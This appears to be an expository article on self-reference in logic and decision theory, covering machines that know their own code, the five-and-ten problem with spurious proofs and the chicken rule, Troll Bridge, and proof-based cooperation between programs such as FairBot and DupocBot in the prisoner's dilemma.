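The island also has a version of the knower paradox. Suppose the native says, "You will never correctly believe that I am a knight." Correctly believing something means believing it when it is true, so correct belief is factive by definition, and any type 1 reasoner can see this. Smullyan proves that if the rules of the island hold, no native can make this statement to a type 1 visitor who believes the rules.

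### Knowing that one is a machine, and which one

If a program can list everything an agent knows, then the agent is, for the purposes of logic, a machine. In 1985 the logician William Reinhardt asked whether such an agent could know that it is a machine, and whether it could know which machine it is. He worked in Epistemic Arithmetic, Stewart Shapiro's system, which adds an operator K for knowledge to Peano Arithmetic. Its axioms include factivity, closure and Kφ → KKφ, and the agent knows these axioms.

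Let W_e be the set of numbers that program number e lists. Reinhardt's two claims differ only in the order of two symbols, and each is a schema that covers every formula φ(x):

- K∃e∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e). The agent knows that some program lists the numbers for which it knows φ(x). Reinhardt called this the strong mechanistic thesis.
- ∃eK∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e). There is a particular program that the agent knows to list those numbers.

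Someone can know in the same way that a lottery has a winner without knowing of anyone that they won.

Reinhardt proved that the second claim contradicts Epistemic Arithmetic. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander 2011) gives a short version of the proof. Suppose a machine knows, for every sentence φ, that it knows φ if and only if program e lists φ. "Program e lists x" is a formula of arithmetic with a variable for the code of a sentence, so the diagonal lemma yields a sentence G for which arithmetic proves G ↔ "program e does not list G". The machine can therefore conclude G ↔ ¬K(G), and the rest of the knower paradox follows. Treating K as an operator no longer blocks the paradox, because a machine that knows its own code can translate K into a predicate of arithmetic.

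Knowledge of factivity enters the proof at only one point, where the machine uses K(G) → G. Without it, Alexander shows, a machine can know its own code. The construction uses Kleene's recursion theorem. For each number e, let T(e) be a theory that contains:

- the axioms of Peano Arithmetic;
- the principle that the machine's knowledge is closed under logic;
- the statement, for every φ, that the machine knows φ if and only if program e lists φ;
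- the statement that the machine knows each of these axioms.

Given e, a program can list everything that follows from T(e). By the recursion theorem, there is an e for which program e lists exactly the consequences of T(e). If the machine knows exactly the sentences on that list, the axioms about its code are true, and so are all the others. Whatever follows from true axioms is true, so the machine knows nothing false, although it does not know this about itself.

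In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) builds a stronger version that satisfies all the axioms of Epistemic Arithmetic and knows all of them except factivity ("if I know φ, then φ"). Löb's theorem applies to this machine, so it knows factivity for a given φ only if it already knows φ.

### How a machine can know that it is some machine

A machine that knows only the strong mechanistic thesis cannot construct G, because it does not know which e to use. Reinhardt conjectured that an agent could consistently know this thesis together with its own factivity, the principle that everything it knows is true, and Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in 2000. The proof is difficult because the principle also applies to itself. Its truth depends on what the machine knows, and the machine uses the principle to derive some of that knowledge.

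Carlson broke this circle by stratifying knowledge, replacing the single operator K with many operators K_α. Roughly, K_αφ means that the agent knows φ by time α. The times are ordinals, which extend the whole numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and later ω·2 and ω·ω. At time α, the agent knows whatever follows from the axioms that mention only earlier times. The axiom K_αφ → φ mentions time α, so the agent can use it only after α. We can therefore prove the axioms true one level at a time.

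The last step is to return to a single K, which Alexander (2013) does in *Fast-collapsing theories*. Suppose φ mentions only times before ω, but its proof uses axioms that mention later ones. A proof uses finitely many axioms, so it mentions finitely many times and leaves infinitely many times before ω free. We can therefore replace the later times with free ones before ω, keeping all the times in the same order. If the axioms depend only on that order, the result is still a valid proof, so the agent already knew φ by time ω. The same holds at ω·2, ω·3 and so on, so knowledge at these times agrees on statements that mention only earlier times, and we can erase the time labels.

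In Carlson's proof, knowledge settles in this way only at multiples of ε₀, a far larger ordinal than ω·ω, and the argument needs deep results about the structure of the ordinals. Alexander's proof is simpler but establishes less. The agent knows that it is truthful and that it is some machine, but when it knows something, it may not know that it knows it. It also knows only a restricted version of the principle that its knowledge is closed under logic.

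The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose both used Gödel's theorems to argue that the human mind is not a machine, because it can see truths that any given machine cannot prove. If the argument relies on the mind's knowledge that it is truthful, Carlson's theorem provides a counterexample. A truthful machine can know that it is truthful, and even that it is a machine, as long as it does not know its own program.

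### Logics without introspection

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) proposes a different solution. The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a self-referential sentence and the three derivability conditions, which for knowledge become necessitation, closure under logic and positive introspection (Kφ → KKφ). Standard logics of knowledge and belief include or imply positive introspection, so adding self-referential sentences to them yields Löb's theorem. In a logic of knowledge with factivity, the agent then knows every sentence, including false ones. In a logic of belief that requires consistent beliefs, the agent believes a contradiction.

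Ahrenbach keeps factivity, closure and necessitation, and drops two principles for both knowledge and belief:

- Positive introspection. An agent that knows φ can no longer infer that it knows φ.
- Negative introspection, ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ. An agent that does not know φ can no longer infer that it does not know φ.

Ahrenbach replaces them with a weaker link between belief and knowledge. In one version, an agent that believes φ does not also believe that it fails to know φ. In the second, which is weaker still, an agent that believes φ does not know that it fails to know φ.

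There is also a good reason, independent of Löb's theorem, to drop negative introspection. Suppose a machine knows only truths and, whenever it does not know a sentence, knows that it does not know it. We could then find out whether the machine knows φ by running its program until it listed either φ or ¬Kφ. But no procedure can decide which sentences follow from a consistent theory that includes Peano Arithmetic, so a machine that knows that much arithmetic cannot always know when it does not know a sentence. Bolander's robot therefore has no general rule that takes it from not knowing where the striped block is to knowing that it should ask, and it needs some other way to check.

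Dropping positive introspection is harder to justify, because it does not remove the knower paradox. Ahrenbach argues that a logic for human-like agents must allow self-referential sentences. Suppose S ↔ ¬KS is a theorem. Factivity gives ¬KS and hence S, and necessitation then gives KS. This contradiction uses only principles that Ahrenbach keeps. The new logics are consistent as long as they have no such theorem, but so are the standard ones.

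Alexander's machine suggests that necessitation is the principle to restrict. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) keeps factivity as a true principle about the machine, but does not let necessitation turn it into something the machine knows. The machine in *A machine that knows its own code* is restricted in a similar way. It still has positive introspection, and knows that it does, even though it can form self-referential sentences about its own program.

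### Is it still knowledge?

Ahrenbach also considers dropping factivity, which would let positive and negative introspection coexist with self-reference. Ahrenbach does not pursue the idea, because an agent could then know falsehoods, which would contradict the whole Western philosophical tradition. Such an agent has beliefs, perhaps very well supported ones, but there seems to be little reason to call them knowledge.

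Alexander's machine gives up much less, since everything it knows is true and it lacks only the general principle that this is so. One could object that the principle is part of the meaning of "know", so the machine does not understand its own symbol K. The objection has some force, because the machine knows that K picks out the sentences that program e lists but cannot establish that all of them are true. Still, a child can know that it is raining without having a view on whether everything the child knows is true. If knowledge depends on how an agent's beliefs relate to the facts, and not on what the agent thinks of them, then the machine has knowledge.

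The machine has no advance guarantee that whatever program e lists next will be true, but another machine can supply one. Alexander describes an infinite family of machines in which each knows the exact code of every other and knows that all the machines ranked below it are truthful. The ranking has no infinite descending chain, in which each machine would know that the next one down is truthful, without end. If the ranking had such a chain, the family could not exist, provided that the machines also knew some elementary facts about computable ordinals.

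## An agent that proves theorems about its own choice

A machine with access to its own code can try to prove what it will do. This causes problems if the machine also makes decisions by proving what payoff each action yields and taking the action with the highest payoff. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent whose only goal is money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It takes the five because it has proved that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing.

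The wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an informal version. An agent knows that it always picks the larger sum. It supposes that it picks the five, infers that five dollars must be more than ten, and so picks the five. This is an obvious blunder, but the formal agent makes no mistake in logic.

### The spurious proof

Demski and Garrabrant write the problem as two programs. A is the agent, and U is the universe, which returns the agent's payoff.

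```
A:  look through proofs, up to some length limit, of sentences like
        "(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)",  x and y from {0, 5, 10}
    if one of them has x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

U:  if A = 10, return 10
    if A = 5, return 5
```

A searches for sentences that mention both programs, so it needs the text of both, which it gets by quining. Let P be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)". If A searches the proofs of Peano Arithmetic (PA), each line below is a theorem of PA.

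1. A = 5 → U = 5, from the code of U.
2. A = 5 → A ≠ 10, because A returns only one value.
3. A = 5 → (A = 10 → U = 0), from line 2, because a false statement implies everything.
4. A = 5 → P, from lines 1 and 3.
5. □P → A = 5, from the code of A: if P has a proof, the search succeeds, since 5 > 0.
6. □P → P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. P, from line 6 by Löb's theorem.

So P has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, because the low payoff it gives the ten depends only on the agent not taking it.

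The proof is valid, and P is true. The arrow stands for material implication, the "if ... then" of formal logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. Since the agent doesn't take the ten, "A = 10 → U = 0" and "A = 10 → U = 10" are both true. The agent's only mistake is to read the first statement as describing what it would get if it took the ten. Experience won't correct this mistake, because the agent never takes the ten, and further thought only confirms the proof.

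*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* compares this agent to a simpler one, which does something disastrous if it can prove that it will, and otherwise drinks coffee. By Löb's theorem, the simpler agent does the disastrous thing. The five-and-ten agent follows the same kind of rule. Since U pays ten dollars for the ten, the second half of P can hold only if the agent doesn't take the ten, so P is equivalent to "the agent takes the five". The agent therefore takes the five if it can prove that it will. Like Henkin's sentence, "the agent takes the five" is equivalent to its own provability, so it is a theorem.

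### Which details matter

Line 5 assumes that the agent will find a proof of P if there is one, but a real search has a limit. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, and with a high enough limit the agent takes the five. With a very low limit it finds no proof and takes the ten by default, so in this case more reasoning leads the agent to a worse choice.

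The default action matters too. The agent needs a proof to take the five, and takes the ten otherwise. If the two bills swapped roles, the same argument would make it take the ten. An agent that leaves its fallback action only when it can prove that an alternative is better has the same weakness. Fallenstein shows in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that such an agent can prove something spurious about the fallback. The problem comes from comparing the action the agent takes with others, so an agent that only has to prove "if I do this, I get at least seven dollars" is safe. It acts on a statement about the action it takes, so if its theory is sound, it gets at least seven dollars.

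A more even-handed agent could look for any proof that assigns a payoff to each bill, then take the bill with the higher payoff. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the correct payoffs follow almost immediately from the code of U.

This protection disappears when the universe is harder to predict. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev explains why in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting its algorithm's output everywhere the algorithm runs.) Suppose that U does a long calculation before it pays out for the ten. A genuine proof has to work through the calculation. The spurious proof doesn't get longer, because line 3 uses only the fact that the agent doesn't take the ten, not what U would do if the agent took it. If the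 long calculation ended in a payoff of zero, the agent might even make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

Slepnev also describes an agent that receives a proof from a helper program, checks it, and takes whatever action it shows to be best. By Löb's theorem, a helper that searches only for a proof that the worse action is best will find one. Checking that every proof is valid therefore doesn't protect the agent from a bad choice.

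### Uncertainty about one's own hardware

An agent that works with probabilities has a similar problem. To find the expected payoff of taking the ten, it has to divide by the probability that it takes the ten. If it is certain that it won't, it has to divide zero by zero. It may seem that this can't happen in practice, because a real machine's hardware might fail and so it can never be certain what it will do.

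Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why uncertainty often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof for the case where it does. And although uncertainty gives the ten an expected payoff, that payoff may not be sensible. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly, because a damaged agent would do many other harmful things. If that is its only reason to go left, its reasoning has failed, even though every probability is well defined.

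*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows how to assign a payoff even to an action with probability zero. An agent that considers such an action concludes that it is in a different universe from the one it believed in, and uses its prior beliefs about universes to work out what would follow. This can support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. But the payoff depends on the prior, so an agent whose prior favours universes where the ten is worthless could still choose the five.

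### Forced exploration

Forced exploration makes an agent take every action occasionally, so that it learns the result of each. Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) examines this repair for an agent that uses a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a market of traders who bet on them. Without exploration, this agent can keep taking the five. One rich trader bets that taking the ten would turn out badly, and the bet is void whenever the agent takes the five, so the trader never loses money. With exploration, the bet sometimes counts, and the agent learns to take the ten in all but a small share of rounds.

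The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Exploration is also dangerous if a single bad action can do lasting damage.

A deeper problem is that exploration shows only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. A theft during exploration may benefit the agent, because the interviewer can't foresee it and may not think a one-off lapse is worth punishing. The agent would then wrongly conclude that it should make a habit of stealing. If it did, the interviewer would see this in its code and not hire it.

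In Garrabrant's version with the two bills, the agent gets a reward for taking the ten, and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the five. The predictor has no more information than the agent does, so it can't predict when the agent will explore. Its prediction is the same whichever bill the agent tries, so taking the ten always looks better. The agent ends up taking the ten almost every time and misses the larger reward.

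### The chicken rule and the order of search

Vladimir Nesov proposed that an agent should act against any proof about its own action, a strategy known as playing chicken with the universe. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) shows how this works for an agent with an oracle that can tell whether PA proves a given sentence. The agent follows three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action.
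2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that PA proves will follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Suppose PA proved "A = 10 → U = 0" for this agent. PA also proves "A = 10 → U = 10" from the code of U, so it would prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent would then take the ten in step 1, and PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, this never happens, so the agent finds only the correct payoffs and takes the ten. The program D follows the same rule as step 1, since it prints 1 if it finds a proof that it prints 0. The universe is still deterministic, but PA can't prove which bill the agent will take.

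One could instead try fixing the agent's search order. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies agents that have the oracle but no explicit chicken rule. For each action, they try the possible payoffs in a fixed order and keep the first one that PA proves the action yields. Suppose the agent tries $0 first for the ten and $5 first for the five. If PA proves that the agent won't take the ten, the agent records $0 for the ten and takes the five. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent won't take the ten.

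Benson-Tilsen proves that only one kind of search order guarantees the best result when the designer doesn't know in advance which action leads to which payoff. For every action, the agent has to start with a payoff at least as good as any it could get. A proof that it won't take some action would then give that action the top score. This is the chicken rule in another form, so changing the search order isn't a separate fix.

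Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unappealing because the agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* objects that spurious proofs can get around it. Suppose an agent always pictures a number just before choosing it, and it can prove from brain scans that it will picture a five. If it chose the ten, it would picture a ten, which contradicts the scans. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent can prove that choosing the ten would have any payoff at all. But the same contradiction also proves that the agent won't choose the ten, so an agent that can consult every proof will still apply the rule. The objection applies only to a limited search that stops just before reaching this conclusion.

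Under this rule, PA also proves that if the agent takes the five, then PA has proved that it won't. So when the agent considers taking the five, it is working out what would happen if PA had proved a falsehood. This does no harm in the five-and-ten problem, because U depends only on which bill the agent takes, but it can do harm when the payoff also depends on whether the agent's logic can be trusted.

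### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents such a case, based on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or wade through the stream below, which is worth 0. Crossing is worth +10 unless PA is inconsistent, in which case a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

The simplest agent for this problem comes from Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. It crosses if PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets +10", and otherwise it wades. The chicken rule is built in, because a proof that the agent won't cross would also prove this sentence and so make it cross. PA can reason about the agent as follows:

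1. Suppose the agent crosses. Then PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets +10".
2. PA can check that this proof exists and that the agent acts on it, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
3. So PA proves that the agent gets +10, and therefore that PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is inconsistent.
5. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

The agent therefore proves that the bridge will blow up if it crosses, so it wades. Wading is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove that the bridge is safe. But its certainty of disaster seems wrong, since crossing can't make PA inconsistent. Eisenstat objects that the argument runs causally backwards, from the action to the proof search that caused it. Preferring short proofs doesn't help. If the search has a length limit, the proof of disaster is still short, while any proof that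 crossing yields +10 must be longer than the limit, or the agent would have found it and crossed.

An agent that weighs risks does no better. Suppose it gives probability zero to anything that PA refutes. If it gives crossing probability zero, it crosses, which is the chicken rule again. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If PA proves that crossing leads to −10, the agent expects −10 from crossing, so it will cross only if the chicken rule applies, and then it will get −10. PA therefore proves "if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10", and by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing leads to −10.

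Here the agent makes a real mistake, since it could have crossed safely. It would refuse even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, and no matter how unlikely it thought an inconsistency was.

Exploration doesn't solve the problem. Demski treats exploration as a randomised chicken rule, because both make an agent take actions it otherwise wouldn't. If the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent explores, a similar proof stops the agent from crossing. An exploring agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely many times, then discover the proof and stop. An agent that learns only from rewards, without reasoning about proofs, can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

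A commenter on Demski's post finds the agent's reasoning sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent agent can do. Demski replies that a chess player considering a move should work out its consequences without first assuming that only a madman would make it. Otherwise the player may reject a good move because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because the player always rejects it. Demski concedes that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and doesn't recommend dropping the chicken rule, because spurious proofs are a much more common problem.

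### Impossible suppositions and material implication

These failures may mean that agents need a theory that nobody has yet. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein point out that a deterministic agent in a deterministic world will take exactly one action, so asking what would happen if its algorithm returned another means supposing something logically impossible. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible supposition a counterpossible. On David Lewis's standard account of counterfactuals, all counterpossibles are true, because no possible world makes the supposition true.

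Yet some conditionals with impossible antecedents seem more sensible than others. Soares and Fallenstein give the example that if P equalled NP, the encryption used on the internet would fail, because many apparently hard problems would be easy. This would still seem right after a proof that P and NP differ. Logicians continue to work on such conditionals, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

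Causal models handle ordinary suppositions by cutting an action off from its causes and changing only its effects. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether the same method could work for logical facts. If an agent faces an exact copy of itself, changing the output of their shared algorithm should change both actions. But it is unclear what else should change when the other player only imitates the agent 80% of the time, or acts on a rough model of it.

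The other reading is that evaluating actions by material implication is itself the mistake. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case with no self-reference. A procedure tries to find the best action for an algorithm that always returns Low. The options High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the algorithm doesn't return Med, and therefore proves "if it returns Med, the payoff is 3". If the procedure considers Med before High, it picks Med. This error doesn't depend on Löb's theorem, which in the five-and-ten problem only explains how an agent can prove what it won't do before it has decided.

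If material implication is to blame, one remedy is for the agent to reason about a different program. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes that the agent consider, for each action, a copy of itself altered to take that action. The altered copy does take the action, so supposing that it does involves no contradiction. But the proposal reintroduces the boundary between agent and world, as noted in a reply to it. Demski and Garrabrant raise the same difficulty about looking at a decision problem from outside. Swapping one agent for another requires first dividing the universe into the agent and everything else, and most of the difficulty is in making that division.

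The two readings are compatible, since an agent that gives up material implication needs some other way to suppose that it acts differently. Troll Bridge suggests that ruling out implications whose first half has been disproved would not be enough. If PA is sound, PA can't prove that Eisenstat's agent won't cross, because such a proof would make the agent cross. So "if the agent crosses, it gets −10" is not spurious in the way that five-and-ten statements are, but it still seems to give the wrong answer about what would happen if the agent crossed.

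## Two programs that prove theorems about each other

In the five-and-ten problem, Löb's theorem leads an agent to take the worse bill. The same theorem can lead two programs to cooperate in a game where standard game theory predicts they won't.

The game is the prisoner's dilemma, played once. With the payoffs Critch uses, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. In this version, the players are programs, and each receives the other's full text before it chooses.

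### Program equilibrium

One simple program obtains its own text by quining, cooperates if the other program's text is identical, and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot and trace it to J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither designer could gain by submitting a different program, because CliqueBot would defect against it. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz named such a pair a program equilibrium, meaning that each program is a best reply to the other in the game of choosing which program to submit. Two programs that always defect are also in program equilibrium, so reading each other's text makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

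CliqueBot's test is so strict that two copies defect against each other if someone adds a comment to one or rewrites it in another programming language. A list of approved texts would help only with programs the designer had thought of. Running the opponent to predict its move also fails, because two programs that run each other never finish.

Barasz and colleagues study a program, FairBot, that looks for a proof instead. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so they call it unexploitable. An opponent can therefore get at most 2 against FairBot. If two FairBots cooperate, they are in program equilibrium.

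### Why two FairBots cooperate

At first it seems that they can't, because each FairBot needs a proof that the other will find a proof that the first will find a proof, and so on without end. Neither has an instruction that lets it go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them at first gave either the wrong answer or a bad argument for the right one.

The code is consistent with both searches succeeding and with both failing. Löb's theorem determines which happens. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The two programs may have different source code. Each line below is a theorem of PA.

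1. □A → B, from the code of FairBot 2.
2. □B → A, from the code of FairBot 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 to 3.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. The regress argument fails because a proof about the other program doesn't have to retrace that program's search. Lines 1 and 2 describe only what each program does if its search succeeds, which can be read directly from the code.

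According to Critch, no program can get the payoff of 3 against FairBot, so a FairBot can't gain by defecting at the last moment. This holds even if the two programs run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time, so that what one prints has no effect on the other. A program that defected at the last moment would have a different text from FairBot's, and FairBot would find no proof that it cooperates.

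When two copies of a program act on proofs about each other, Löb's theorem leads them to take whichever action requires a proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two copies of it defect against each other if they can search far enough, because "both copies defect" follows from its own provability and is therefore provable by Löb's theorem. This happens even though the program looks more generous than FairBot, since it cooperates by default.

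### Searches with a limit

A FairBot that runs on a computer needs a limit on its proof search, or it might never stop. Critch and colleagues call the limited version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Later work calls it DupocBot.

```
DupocBot(k), given the text of an opponent:
    look through all proofs of at most k characters for a proof that
        the opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k)
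    if there is one, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

Its mirror image, CupodBot(k), cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects. The limit can change the outcome even against a program that always defects. CupodBot(10) cooperates with that program because ten characters are too few to write the proof. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

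When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, a higher limit doesn't obviously help, since the copy's search gets longer too. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a formula p(k) about a number k, such as "DupocBot(k) cooperates with itself". Suppose a theory proves, for all k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) holds. Then there is a number k̂ such that the theory proves p(k) for every k above k̂.

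The theorem makes these assumptions about the proof system:

- It can represent every computable function, as PA can.
- It can write the number k in roughly log k symbols, as binary notation does.
- It allows abbreviations, so a proof need not repeat a long expression.
- Some computable function E limits the cost of checking proofs. If φ has a proof of at most k characters, the system can prove that fact in at most E(k) characters, and it can prove that this holds in general.

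The limit f(k) must also eventually exceed E applied to any fixed multiple of log k. Critch expects E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in a practical theorem prover, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k. For DupocBot, f(k) = k.

The search succeeds because the proof it needs grows slowly with k. The proof of the theorem covers all large k at once, so its length is fixed. Applying it to one particular k, such as a trillion, adds a few lines that contain that number, and their length grows with its number of digits, which is roughly the logarithm of k. The limit grows much faster, so a large enough k leaves plenty of room for the proof.

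"For large enough k" therefore means that the result holds for every k above some threshold. The theorem doesn't give the threshold's value, which depends on the proof system and the programs. It also doesn't cover smaller k, although two DupocBots defect if k is too small for any relevant proof.

Critch extends the result to two programs with different texts and different limits. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and must search further when its opponent's text is longer. Any two such programs cooperate once both limits exceed some threshold.

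### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter way to prove cooperation. His lemma states that if a theory proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains it with a group of agents, where x means that everyone in the group cooperates. The group is trustworthy in the narrow sense that □x → x holds, meaning that if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, then everyone does. The lemma assumes that the group cooperates if there is a proof that it is trustworthy. The lemma's proof uses only the derivability conditions P1 and P2.

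1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by P1 and P2.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by P1.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

This proof needs no specially built self-referential sentence, unlike the proof of Löb's theorem. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* puts its length at about 6 lines, compared with about 18 for an argument that has to prove Löb's theorem first. The paper also applies the lemma to three agents that may use different proof systems. Each agent checks that the group is trustworthy before it cooperates.

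According to *Is there only one FairBot?*, however, Payor's condition is equivalent to FairBot's. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □x → x only if it proves x, so checking that the group is trustworthy is equivalent to looking for a proof that everyone cooperates.

The lemma also doesn't show that the agents are safe from exploitation. Suppose one member of the group always defects, so that PA refutes x. Proving □x → x would then mean proving that x has no proof, and so that PA is consistent. PA can't prove this, by Gödel's second theorem, so the others defect. Löb's theorem is therefore unnecessary for showing that the agents cooperate, but showing that nobody can exploit them still requires it or Gödel's. The wiki entry *Payor's Lemma* mentions another possible advantage, that the lemma might extend to agents that reason with probabilities.

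### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot(k) meets CupodBot(k). Löb's theorem doesn't settle it, because DupocBot needs a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot cooperates only when its own search fails. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the problem for a specific proof system, S.

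S consists of PA and two extra symbols, one for each action. A further axiom states that one of these symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, but not which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Nothing in S tells the two actions apart, so exchanging their symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Exchanging the two actions everywhere in DupocBot's text, including in the statement it tries to prove, gives CupodBot. The same exchange turns CupodBot into DupocBot.
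2. A search succeeds after the exchange exactly when it succeeded before, so the exchange reverses what each program does.
3. DupocBot's action against CupodBot is therefore the opposite of CupodBot's action against DupocBot, and exactly one of them cooperates.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every k, however small. CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects, but neither program finds a proof of what the other does.

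The result depends on the symmetry of S. In a system that always writes "cooperate" as 1 and "defect" as 0, swapping the actions could change the length of a proof, and the argument would no longer be exact. Even in S, a sentence has to refer to a program by a number, and an ordinary numeral would stay the same when the actions were swapped. Duclaux and colleagues therefore gave programs names that contain the action symbols.

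The table gives the outcomes for four programs in S when k is large enough. C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and the action of the program on the left comes first.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| Always defects | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| DupocBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| CupodBot | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D |

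Duclaux and colleagues also correct an example from the earlier paper. A program called DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues said it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. But if DIMCID defects, that statement is true whatever the opponent does, because "I cooperate" is false. So a proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, and by the bounded Löb theorem it defects against every opponent once k is large enough. DIMCID makes the same mistake as the five-and-ten agent, except that its spurious proof is about the opponent's action instead of a payoff.

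### Proofs checked in Lean

Arguments about nested searches are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote theirs in about 159,000 lines of Lean 4, a language in which a small program checks every step of a proof. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and language models wrote most of the rest. Readers don't have to trust the models, but they do have to trust Lean and the logic library the code builds on, and check that ten basic definitions express what they should.

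About 96,000 of the lines deal with how much work it takes to check a proof, which Critch had only estimated. For S, the code proves that a polynomial of degree 16 bounds the work. This bound is much weaker than Critch's estimate, but it is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs that are very short compared with k. The bounded Löb theorem therefore holds for S without unproved assumptions about proof lengths.

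Earlier in 2026, Berns's Lean library ModalAgents covered the programs of Barasz and colleagues, whose proof searches have no limit. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML that year, covers nine programs. The paper's automated pipeline reproved 40 of the 45 theorems about how these programs play against each other.

### Shared logic

Two FairBots that use different theories still cooperate if the theories have a common part strong enough for the argument from Löb's theorem. Barasz and colleagues point out that the theories may even contradict each other. For example, a FairBot that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" cooperates with one that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent".

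More selective programs depend much more on the choice of theory. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it could defect and get 3. PrudentBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, avoids this with a second check. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this stronger theory to cooperate with FairBot. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because it finds no proof that the program will cooperate. PA can't prove that there is no such proof, since it would then prove its own consistency.

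PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but a small change to its opponent can make PrudentBot defect. *Is there only one FairBot?* discusses a variant of FairBot that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. The variant is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. But PrudentBot defects against it, because PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency to show that the variant passes PrudentBot's second check.

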